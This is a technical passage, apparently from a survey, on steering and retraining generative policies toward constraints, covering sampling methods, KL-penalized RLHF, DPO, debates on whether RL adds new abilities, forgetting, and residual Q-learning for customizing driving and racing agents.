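A predictor can also look accurate and still make the output worse. *LatticeSMC* (2026) describes one that explained 90% of the variation in future scores across prompts, but whose correlation with the future score among partial outputs for the same prompt was −0.04. It had learned which prompts tend to score well, but resampling only compares particles for the same prompt. With 32 particles, using it lowered the average score by 0.05 relative to using no learned predictor. Developers should therefore test a predictor on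 several partial outputs for each prompt. For another score in the same paper, differences between partial outputs accounted for at most 14% of the variation in exp(score/β), so even a perfect predictor would have helped little.

*Sampling for Quality* (2026) estimates the look-ahead during generation instead of training a predictor. It resamples after each block of tokens and uses Metropolis–Hastings moves to refresh the particles.

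The backtracking sampler of Rohatgi and colleagues corrects a predictor's errors while keeping only a single partial response. At each step, it either adds a token or deletes the latest one. The chance of adding a token is proportional to its reference probability times the rating of the resulting text, and the chance of deleting is proportional to the rating of the current text. If the ratings are exact, the sampler deletes half the time. If it has entered a branch that the predictor overrated, the continuations have low ratings, so it tends to backtrack. Over a long run, the time it spends at each complete response is proportional to the response's reference probability times its final rating. When the final rating is exact, this gives the target distribution. This takes extra time because the sampler moves back and forth even with perfect ratings.

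### Learned baselines for rejection sampling

Rejection sampling can also work one step at a time. The reference policy proposes a next step, and the sampler accepts it with probability exp((V̂ − V_max)/β), where V̂ is the estimated soft value after the step and V_max is an upper bound on all values. This reproduces the guided policy exactly and needs only samples from the model, but it can reject many proposals unnecessarily. If every option at a given step has a value 3β below the bound, the sampler rejects about 95% of proposals even though all the options are equally good.

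*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed bound with a learned baseline that depends on the current situation. In the case just described, the baseline would be close to the options' actual value, and the sampler would accept most of them. When a proposal's value exceeds the baseline, the formula gives an acceptance probability above 1. The sampler has to treat this as 1, so the best steps appear slightly less often than they should. A setting δ limits how often this happens, and lowering it makes sampling more accurate but slower.

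They tested the method on LLaDA-8B, a language model that starts with a fully masked text and fills in the tokens over several rounds. The prompt asked for a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C, and each correct letter earned a third of a point. Cost is measured relative to one ordinary response:

| Method | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.766 | 1.00 |
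| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Stepwise rejection, β = 0.3 | 0.863 | 1.98 |
| Learned baselines, β = 0.3 | 0.885 | 1.21 |
| Stepwise rejection, β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 12.60 |
| Learned baselines, β = 0.1 | 0.917 | 1.59 |

The margins of error on the scores are about 0.02, so at each β the baselines gave about the same average score as full stepwise rejection. At β = 0.1 they used an eighth of the compute. They can also improve the score modestly with much less compute than a second response takes, whereas best-of-N has to generate at least one extra response. These compute figures exclude training the value estimate and the baselines.

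Another test used a simple two-dimensional generator that produced the desired outcome about once in a thousand tries. Sampling with learned baselines took 5.5 times as much computation as drawing an ordinary sample, compared with 69 times for stepwise rejection. Neither sampler reproduced the reweighted policy, because both relied on the same imperfect value estimate. Taking the best of three outputs brought the result close to the target.

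### How value errors build up

When a sampler follows the estimated soft values, its output can be wrong even if the sampling itself is perfect. Madhow and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the guided policy and the reweighted policy. If scores lie between −Bβ and Bβ, and the estimate at each of T steps has a root-mean-square error of εβ, the distance is at most

½ × exp(2B) × √T × ε

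The square root appears because total variation distance grows at most as the square root of the KL divergence between two policies. That divergence is the sum of their expected per-step divergences, each of which grows with the square of the value error. In the previous section's example of a judge that overrates strings ending in *a*, the distance is about 0.19 after 100 letters and 0.37 after 400, so quadrupling the length roughly doubles it.

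This is milder than Zhu and Lu's condition, which requires the error per step to shrink as 1/T. Their condition concerns how long a sampler needs to correct the predictor's errors, while the square-root bound describes how far the output drifts if nothing corrects them.

Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, and a soft value can guide each step. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) shows that the number of training trajectories needed for a value error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε². To keep the total error constant, a generator with twice as many steps needs about twice as many training trajectories. The guarantee assumes that the chosen type of value estimate can represent the true values, and that the sampler draws exactly from each guided step. Practical samplers choose among a few candidates,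 which adds an error that the guarantee leaves out. Madhow and colleagues account for the sampling error of their own method.

The constants in these bounds are large. Over 50 steps, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 requires ε below about 0.004 when B = 1 and below about 0.0005 when B = 2. The *LatticeSMC* predictor had a typical error of 4.3 nats. The bounds are more useful for predicting how errors grow with length than for certifying a particular system.

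Liang and Yu's experiments show that guidance can help without meeting such limits. They ran Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on the prompt "cat" and scored how well each image compressed. At each step, the sampler drew several candidates and used estimated values to choose among them. The average score rose from −96 to −73, and the average over the worst fifth of images rose from −123 to −90. Changing the objective to penalize bad outcomes more heavily raised these averages to −67 and −78. The modified objective is therefore useful when a constraint is mainly meant to prevent the worst outputs. When they scored visual appeal instead, the gains were slight. The score rose from 5.88 to 5.92 with ordinary guidance and to 5.93 with the modified objective.

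### Choosing a method

Whole-response sampling is the natural choice when checking a finished response takes little compute and the reference policy often complies. Rejection sampling is exact and easy to implement. A service that limits the number of draws also needs a fallback for a strict rule, such as a fixed refusal when no candidate passes. With 80% compliance and four draws, the service returns the fallback about once in 600 responses. For a graded score, soft best-of-N or Metropolis–Hastings fits the chosen β better than best-of-N does.

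Long outputs usually require steering during generation, and the right method depends on how reliably partial responses can be checked. A parser is reliable enough to mask invalid tokens, preferably with a correction for the probability that each continuation will end up satisfying the constraint and a check that the text can finish within the length limit. A learned predictor that ranks partial responses well can guide token choices directly. If its ratings are rough but the final score is exact, sequential Monte Carlo or backtracking can use extra computation to correct some of its mistakes. If no available check judges partial responses better than chance, none of these methods will help much.

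Masking and token guidance are the best options when latency is tight, since they add little work per token and the user can read the text as it appears. Best-of-N can be quick on parallel hardware, but the user sees nothing until every candidate is finished and scored. Masking and guidance need access to next-token probabilities, while rejection sampling and best-of-N work with any model that returns text.

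Each of these methods requires extra computation for every response. A developer who expects millions of requests may prefer to train the constraint into the policy, which requires the extra computation only once.

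## Training the constraint into the policy

People use "retraining" to mean two things. One is adjusting the policy's weights until its ordinary responses follow the reweighted distribution, so that generating a response takes no more computation than before. That distribution is an exact target, and it is also the target of the run-time methods. The other is giving the policy an ability that the reference policy lacks, such as teaching Welsh to a chatbot that almost never writes it.

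In *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) train the reweighting into robot policies and image generators that produce their output in one or a few steps. They compute how a batch of outputs would have to move to match the reweighted distribution, then train the generator to produce the moved outputs directly. Moving the outputs at run time would slow down generators chosen for their speed. Across 56 robot tasks, the trained policies had the best average result of the methods compared.

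### RLHF with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to do the first job for language models. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to maximize the objective J from the first section, with the reward model's output as the score. To add a new constraint, the developer adds a term to that score. The model generates responses, and the training algorithm raises the probability of those that score better than expected. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average.

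The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the KL penalty splits into one charge per token:

log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = Σ log[π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far)]

The score usually arrives at the end of the response, while the KL penalty applies to each token. A token's penalty is β times the log of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and training raises the second to 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged. The second token's penalty is then β × log 3, or about 1.10β, and the other two have none. A token that training has made less likely has a negative penalty, but the average total penalty over the trained policy's own responses is β times the KL divergence, which can't be negative. Because each token has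 its own penalty, the algorithm can locate where a response departed from the reference policy.

### KL-penalized training as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues argue that this procedure is better seen as inference than as reinforcement learning. They treat a language model as a distribution whose variety is worth keeping, rather than as a way to find one best action. The reference policy is then the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence for response y, and Bayes' rule gives π_β as the posterior. By the shortfall identity, maximizing J means minimizing KL(π ‖ π_β). Statisticians call this variational inference, which means fitting a manageable distribution to a posterior they can't compute.

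As evidence, they note that maximizing reward without the KL penalty makes a model collapse onto a few texts, whereas the method of Khalifa and colleagues, which minimizes a divergence without reinforcement learning, works well. They therefore attribute RLHF's success to the divergence.

The algebra is correct, but practice departs from its assumptions in several ways. For example, a network may be unable to represent the posterior, and with a small β the closest policy it can represent may be much narrower than the posterior, as in Dymetman's toy case.

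Developers also stop training long before it reaches the optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a common value for the KL coefficient β. At that value, if a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy's odds of a correct answer are exp(1000) times the reference policy's. It would almost always solve any problem that the reference policy solves once in a billion tries. Real models fall far short of this. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained a model with no KL penalty, and its first-try success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. In such a run, the result depends far more on when training stops than on β.

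That run is also an example of the third departure, because without a KL term the posterior is no longer the objective's unique optimum. Training can still produce a useful policy, because the policy starts at the reference and learns from its own samples. Reward maximization without a penalty therefore often works if training stops in time, which weakens the first half of the contrast.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on settings such as β and doesn't yet explain why the average reward in RLHF grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The reweighting formula partly explains this growth. If scores under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, reweighting to a divergence of D nats raises the average score by σ√(2D). Training would show the same square-root pattern if it passed close to the reweighted policies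 for smaller and smaller β.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same posterior without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. It assumes that people prefer response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) now stands for 1/(1 + exp(−x)). As the first section showed, the difference between two scores equals β times the difference between the log-ratios. Substituting this gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy alone. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, training minimizes

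−log σ(β × [log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l])

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for y_w and −3 for y_l. The policy then implies that people prefer y_w with probability σ(0.5), or about 62%. The next training step raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l with a strength proportional to the remaining 38%, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly with high confidence have little effect.

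To train a constraint this way, a developer can pair a compliant response with a violating response to the same prompt. But if the compliant response is preferred in every pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, whatever β is, so the labels amount to a prohibition. To reproduce the penalty of 3β from the earlier example with β = 0.1, the compliant response should be preferred in only σ(0.3), or 57%, of the pairs. If developers label every pair by the rule and stop training early, the strength of the constraint depends on when they stop.

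The DPO loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If both fall by 5, the loss stays the same, and the lost probability goes to responses that may not appear in any preference pair. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as only implicit, through the reference model in the formula. Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO needed almost no tuning and did as well as or better than existing RLHF algorithms. They left open how well DPO generalizes beyond its training data.

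### The direction of the KL divergence

Training can minimize KL(π ‖ target), often called the reverse KL, or KL(target ‖ π), the forward KL. The reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so training can sample from the current policy. The forward KL needs samples from the target, and minimizing it is ordinary supervised training on those samples.

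The difference between forward and reverse KL matters when the policy can't match the target. For example, suppose an email's greeting and sign-off should both be formal or both be casual. The target gives each matching combination 49% and each mismatch 1%, but the policy can only choose the greeting and sign-off independently. Under the forward KL, the best such policy keeps both styles by making each choice formal half the time, but half its emails are mismatched. Under the reverse KL, the best policy produces a mismatch in only about 5% of emails, but it writes one matching combination 95% of the time and almost never writes the other.

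The reverse KL can't be used for a strict prohibition because, as Dymetman points out, it is infinite for every policy that can break the rule, which includes any ordinary language model. The developer has to use a finite penalty or switch to the forward KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls sampling from the target intractable and approximates the forward KL within groups of responses. But when the reference policy often complies, rejection sampling gives exact samples from the target, so the developer can train on the responses that pass.

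GX-Chen and colleagues argue against blaming the reverse KL for lost variety, because a flexible enough policy reaches the target with either direction of the KL. They ask instead whether the target itself is varied. At β = 0.001, if two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by 0.1, the target makes the higher-scoring one about 10^43 times as likely as the other. When scores are equal, the target keeps the reference proportions, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one at any β. In one of their examples, the better of two good answers scores 1.0 instead of 0.75 but is less likely under the reference policy. The target gives it the higher probability only when β is below about 0.13. They propose adjusting the scores so that all good answers become equally likely, which suits a search for new molecules or proofs. Someone adding a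 constraint usually wants to keep the reference proportions, so they should use the original target.

The direction of the penalty is a separate choice, and it changes the target. With KL(π_ref ‖ π) as the penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example with 20% violations, the two penalties lead to very different results:

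| Score penalty for a violation | Violations, usual KL penalty | Violations, KL(π_ref ‖ π) penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3β | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| 10β | 0.0011% | 1.8% |

Developers may use a different KL penalty from the usual KL(π ‖ π_ref) without knowing it. In the form of GRPO that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes, the KL term changes a token's log-probability with a strength of β × (π_ref/π − 1). Averaged over tokens sampled from the model, this is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π). It nearly matches the usual penalty's gradient close to the reference policy, but it resists much more strongly when training pushes a token's probability very low. The term for each token also depends only on that token's ratio, so it ignores later departures from the reference policy that the token makes more likely.

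Experiments on whether a KL penalty preserves variety give mixed results. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) finds that training with the reverse KL, or with no KL term, reduces the chance that at least one of many attempts solves a problem. Training with the forward KL produced several styles of solution, while the reverse KL produced one. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried six coefficients for a penalty toward the initial policy on a half-billion-parameter model. On a meal-planning task, a coefficient of 0.3 kept a diversity score of 0.93, and 83% of problems had a correct answer among eight attempts. On a mathematical task, the same coefficient cut that success rate to 21%, while rehearsing correct solutions found during training gave 82%. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) gives a theoretical reason: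 the penalty preserves variety when the base model is already capable but holds back learning when it is weak.

### Does reinforcement learning only amplify?

The second kind of retraining has to produce behavior that the reference policy lacks, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do this. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Researchers in this area call the reference policy the base model.

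Yue and colleagues compared base models from several families, with up to 32 billion parameters, to their reinforcement-trained versions. They measured pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among k attempts. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. On a hard competition exam, the trained model solved almost no problem that the base model couldn't.

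Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. In one set, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems. They also checked whether the base model would write the trained model's solutions, but this evidence is weaker because it covers only two problems. They then tested a distilled model, one trained on a stronger model's worked solutions. It scored above its base model at every k, so the new data did extend what the model could solve.

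Reweighting explains only half of this pattern. With a correct checker, the reweighted policy raises the chance of success on every problem the base model can solve, so its pass@k can't be lower than the base model's for any k. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts succeeds at least once in 256 attempts 92% of the time. If training reduces that 1% to zero while raising success rates on other problems, the trained policy has moved away from the reweighted one. The falling curves are therefore evidence that training imitates the reweighted policy poorly, as well as evidence that it doesn't extend the model to problems the base model can't solve.

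### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what the base model can already do, a sampler should be able to get similar results without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the base model's probability for each complete response to the fourth power and renormalizing. This gives the reweighted policy with β = 1/3 and the base model's log-probability of the response as the score, so it needs no answer checker.

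Lowering the temperature sharpens each next-token choice separately, which differs from sharpening the distribution over complete responses. Suppose one opening leads to a single response with probability 0.4, and another leads to three responses with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of complete responses and renormalizing gives the first opening a 57% chance, but doing the same to the probabilities of the openings gives it 31%. Karan and Du therefore used Metropolis–Hastings, repeatedly rewriting the text from a random position onward and accepting or rejecting the result. They compared this with a model trained with GRPO only on mathematics, using tests of competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science questions (GPQA).

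| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| | Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| | Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| | GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Base | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| | Low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% |
| | Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
| | GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

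Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics for the Qwen model and did better on programming for both the Qwen and Phi models. Its pass@k on MATH500 also didn't drop below the base model's. However, low temperature alone accounts for most of the gain on mathematics, and the Phi model hardly learned from GRPO, so it is a weak baseline. The sampler generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation, and training would remove this overhead. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces it by rewriting mainly where the model is uncertain about the next token.

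The experiment shows that the base model could already achieve a large part of the improvement. It doesn't rule out that longer or better training would add something else.

### Longer training and newer studies

ProRL, a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues, is the main response to these results. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, ordinary runs stall after a few hundred steps because the KL penalty from a fixed reference policy comes to dominate. ProRL keeps the penalty but periodically makes the current policy the new reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes using the same reset after programming scores suddenly fell. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarizes the claim that ProRL made some problems solvable that extensive sampling from the base model had not solved.

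Resets alone can't explain new abilities. If every stage reached its exact target, n stages with coefficient β would give the same policy as one stage with coefficient β/n, and a response with probability zero would stay at zero. But networks share weights across prompts, so success on one problem can change behaviour on another. The reweighting formula omits this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

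*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies that sharing in a small artificial world where a model must learn to switch its approach after a failure. Every successful group, on any of the world's rules, strengthened the same mechanism. Whether training went beyond sharpening depended on how many groups were likely to contain a success with the new action, which a developer can estimate in advance. With groups of eight and a success rate of one in a thousand, about 80 of 10,000 groups would contain a success. At one in a million, the expected number is 0.08, so training would usually have nothing to reinforce. The fitted relationship failed for model sizes outside those tested, so it is only a rough guide for planning.

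In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models of up to 32 billion parameters with the reasoning models they were trained from. He split every gain into finishing within the token limit, being right once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. This last part, which he calls reach, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model solved, 3.5% held up after more sampling or a reading of the solution. On problems where the trained models had gained by finishing more often, they scored 68% at a limit of about 4,000 tokens, compared with 44% for the starting models. The starting models reached 80% on these problems with 64,000 tokens. For a later version of ProRL, finishing more often accounted for the whole gain on physics at the token limit used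 in its training.

Other results conflict with this. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information over many steps, and the trained model's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in 16. That is more than a small improvement, but 16 attempts are too few to find the crossovers Yue and colleagues saw at higher k. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to unfinished base models and raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. It also found that a base model's pass@k predicts how well training will work.

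*Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes that the answer depends on what the base model has before training. It cites experiments in which a model had the separate skills but had never seen them combined, and reinforcement learning taught it combinations that carried over to new tasks. This explanation fits most of the evidence better than either blanket claim. However, *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from final scores may need exponentially many of them to improve much on the base model.

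When used to add a constraint, reinforcement learning can make a rare behavior common and sometimes combine existing skills, but it needs successes to learn from. The public studies of pass@k cover moderate model sizes and training runs, so they don't settle what the largest runs can add.

### Forgetting and the KL divergence

Training on a constraint may damage unrelated abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robot task. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a binary reward and no KL penalty. At the same level of success on the new task, it preserved old abilities much better than supervised training did.

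They found that forgetting followed KL(π_ref ‖ π), measured only on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits, and 71% for language models. The digit task accepted many labelings as correct, so they could compute the correct labels that moved the model least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore came from the learned distribution. Reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model's because it learns from the model's own samples.

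Later studies found a weaker link. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, with only six data points for each model and task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also preserves more of a model's internal circuits, which may explain some of the forgetting that the divergence doesn't predict.

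*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) explains why the measure can fail. It proves a bound on how much of an old ability a model can lose, and the bound depends on the KL divergence over text from the old task. A penalty on new prompts controls that divergence only if the new prompts resemble the old ones. A developer who trains a chatbot to withhold home addresses should therefore include ordinary prompts in training and measure the divergence on them too.

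### Does reasoning training keep the KL term?

There is no standard practice on whether to keep the KL term during training. Yue and colleagues removed it in their runs, following two well-known training recipes, and Dymetman reports the argument that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* cites other work in which a carefully designed KL penalty improved accuracy and stability, and ProRL keeps the term alongside its resets.

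Small coefficients may do little. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 was much lower. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), removing the penalty from GRPO raised a forgetting rate from 20.0% to 22.9%, well within the margin of error. Learning from the model's own samples may already account for much of the effect that people attribute to the penalty. The penalty is still useful for training in a constraint, because without it a policy that always gives the same compliant reply scores as well as a varied one.

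### Signs of failed imitation and of missing ability

A developer can check the imitation by comparing the trained policy with run-time samples from the reweighted policy. For one prompt, the log-ratio minus score/β should be the same for every response. A wide spread means training has favored some responses for reasons unrelated to the score. With a prohibition, the average log-ratio should be −log p, where p is the reference policy's compliance rate. If p is 80% and the trained policy always complies but has an average log-ratio of 2.0 nats, it has moved about 1.8 nats further from the reference than necessary to comply.

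Other signs are repeated phrases, a pass@k curve that falls below the reference policy's, and a trained policy that does worse than rejection sampling from the reference policy. In each case, the reference policy can produce the behavior, but training has failed to capture it. The developer can try more varied prompts, supervised training on accepted samples, or an earlier stopping point, and can keep using the run-time method in the meantime.

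When the policy lacks the required ability, run-time sampling also fails, and nearly every training group contains no successful response. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the problems that most need new reasoning then provide no learning signal. Lowering β doesn't help, because the algorithm has no successful response to make more likely. The policy needs examples from people or a stronger model, or easier tasks that lead up to the hard one. Korbak found that using human feedback from the start of pretraining tends to work better than adding it only during fine-tuning, although few developers can afford to restart pretraining.

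If training plateaus because the KL penalty cancels further gains, even though successes still occur, the developer needs to lower β or change the reference policy. Either change alters how the penalty limits distance from the original policy, so the developer has to test the old abilities again. A policy that has learned the missing behavior from new examples can also serve as the new reference, and reweighting can then adjust how often the behavior appears.

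## Adding a requirement when the policy's original reward is unknown

Suppose a company has a driving policy that works well and now wants the car to stay in the right-hand lane. The engineers can write a score for keeping right, but they may not have the reward from the original training. If the policy learned by copying human drivers, nobody wrote one down. Training on the new score alone would give a car that keeps right but does most other things poorly. Li, Tang and colleagues (2023) call this problem policy customization in *Residual Q-Learning*. The goal is a policy that does well on a weighted sum of the unknown old reward and the known new one.

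Residual Q-learning changes the values of actions. Its name is easy to confuse with "residual RL", in which a small added network changes the actions a frozen policy proposes. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) uses residual RL with a known task reward.

### Deriving the residual recursion

Li and colleagues assume that the old policy is optimal for some reward r plus an entropy bonus, which pays α for each nat of randomness in the choice of action. Its probabilities then have the form

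π_ref(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the normalizer and Q is the value of taking action a in situation s:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × average over s′ of α log Z(s′)

The factor γ, usually just below 1, discounts later rewards. Taking logs of the first equation gives

α log π_ref(a|s) = Q(s,a) − α log Z(s)

The log-probabilities therefore contain the old values, except for a constant in each situation.

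The new policy should maximize ωr + r_new, where ω is the weight on the old reward, with an entropy bonus of β. Its values satisfy

Q_new(s,a) = ωr(s,a) + r_new(s,a) + γ × average over s′ of β log Σ exp(Q_new(s′,a′)/β)

Let Q_res be the added value, Q_new − ωQ. Subtracting ω times the old equation from the new one removes r:

Q_res(s,a) = r_new(s,a) + γ × average over s′ of [β log Σ exp(Q_new(s′,a′)/β) − ωα log Z(s′)]

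Q_new(s′,a′) is equal to Q_res(s′,a′) + ωα log π_ref(a′|s′) + ωα log Z(s′). The last term is the same for every action, so it comes out of the log-sum and cancels the subtracted term. Writing w for ωα, what remains is

Q_res(s,a) = r_new(s,a) + γ × average over s′ of β log Σ exp([Q_res(s′,a′) + w log π_ref(a′|s′)]/β)

The new policy picks each action with probability proportional to

π_ref(a|s)^(w/β) × exp(Q_res(s,a)/β)

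Neither formula contains r, Q or Z. The engineers usually don't know α either, but it appears only inside w, which they can tune directly.

### An example with three actions

A car is behind a slow truck and can overtake, stay or move right. The old rewards for these actions, which the engineers don't know, are 2, 1 and 0, and α is 1. The old policy therefore chooses them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The new requirement gives a reward of 3 for moving right. Because there is only one decision, Q_res is the new reward.

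With w = β = 1, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 1.808 (0.090 × exp(3)). Dividing by their sum gives 24%, 9% and 67%. An engineer who knew the old rewards would add them to the new ones, get totals of 2, 1 and 3, and arrive at the same probabilities.

Other values of w give these results, with β still at 1:

| w | Overtake | Stay | Move right | Move right if there is no new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
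| 0.5 | 11% | 7% | 82% | 19% |
| 1 | 24% | 9% | 67% | 9% |
| 2 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.6% |

The last column shows that without a new requirement, the old policy stays the same only when w equals β. A smaller w makes the policy more random, and a larger w makes it less random.

### The relation to the KL penalty

When w equals β, the recursion is the soft value recursion from the section on single actions, with an ordinary average over the environment's random outcomes. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, prove that residual Q-learning then finds the same policy as maximizing the new reward with a KL penalty toward the old policy. For other values of w, the objective is

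(new reward) − w × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (β − w) × entropy of π

So the calculation doesn't depend on the assumption about the old policy. The assumption matters for claiming that the new policy still optimizes for the old goal, because the reward implied by a policy's probabilities may not be the one its trainers intended (see the first section).

In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend residual Q-learning to policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy's probabilities directly. They argue that, under certain assumptions, KL-regularized training in general balances the old and new requirements at the level of rewards. By the algebra above, a KL coefficient of β gives the old reward a weight of β/α. Lowering β therefore makes the old task count for less and the policy less random. Residual Q-learning can adjust the old task's weight and the policy's randomness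 separately.

### Four control tasks

Li and colleagues tested residual Q-learning on four simulated tasks. For each task, they trained one policy by reinforcement learning on the old reward and a second to imitate the first. They then customized both policies without using the old reward. For comparison, they trained another policy on the old and added rewards together.

| Task and new requirement | Measure | Reinforcement-trained policy | Imitation-trained policy | Trained on both rewards |
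|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart; keep the cart central | Average distance from center | 0.15 → 0.05 | 0.19 → 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Drive a car up a hill; avoid pushing backward | Backward pushes per episode | 42.3 → 37.9 | 64.4 → 41.1 | 27.9 |
| Drive on a highway; keep right | Lane position, from 0 (left) to 1 (right) | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.50 → 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Park a car; don't touch the boundaries | Episodes without a touch | 57.6% → 96.1% | 11.3% → 66.1% | 74.2% |

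The success rates of the reinforcement-trained policies on their original tasks fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. But on the hill task, customization achieved less than a third of the reduction that training on both rewards did. On the parking task, the customized policy avoided the boundaries more often than the policy trained on both rewards, but earned somewhat less of the original reward. Li and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to approximation errors in the networks.

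They also tried a more familiar approach on the parking task, subtracting the KL penalty from the new reward and running soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. It failed to find a policy that could park well. One of their explanations is that a policy can be close to the old one in KL divergence without accomplishing the old task. But residual Q-learning optimizes the same kind of objective, so that can't be the whole reason. Their more convincing explanation is that putting log-probabilities into the reward makes the value function harder to learn, whereas the residual method only has to learn the added part. Soft actor-critic also failed when they gave it w log π_ref plus the new reward, which in theory has the same solution as residual Q-learning. A shortcut that adds a value function learned for the new reward alone also did much worse on this task.

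### Planning at run time

When a simulator or learned model can predict what each action will do, customization doesn't require training a new policy. Li and colleagues combined the residual recursion with a tree search on the highway task and got an average lane position of 0.96, about the same as with a newly trained policy. The search used the simulator as a perfect model and works only with a limited set of actions.

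Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Residual-MPPI*, handle continuous actions such as steering angles. Their planner extends model predictive path integral control, a descendant of the path-averaging methods described earlier. At each moment it does the following:

1. It simulates the old policy's most likely actions for a short time ahead, which gives a first plan.
2. It adds random noise to this plan to make hundreds or thousands of variants.
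3. It scores each variant by its new reward plus w times the old policy's log-probability for its actions.
4. It averages the variants, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and carries out only the first action before planning again.

The main test used GT Sophy 1.0, a racing agent that has beaten the best human players of Gran Turismo Sport. It often cuts across the grass, which would be dangerous in a real car. The researchers wanted the agent to stay on the course and had access to its policy network. The planner looked 15 steps (about 1.5 seconds) ahead and compared 500 variants at a time.

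| Driver | Lap time (seconds) | Off-course steps per lap |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy 1.0 | 117.8 | 93.1 |
| Residual-MPPI | 123.3 | 9.0 |
| Residual-MPPI, model updated on its own driving | 122.9 | 4.4 |
| Residual Q-learning, 80,000 laps of training | 130.0 | 0.9 |

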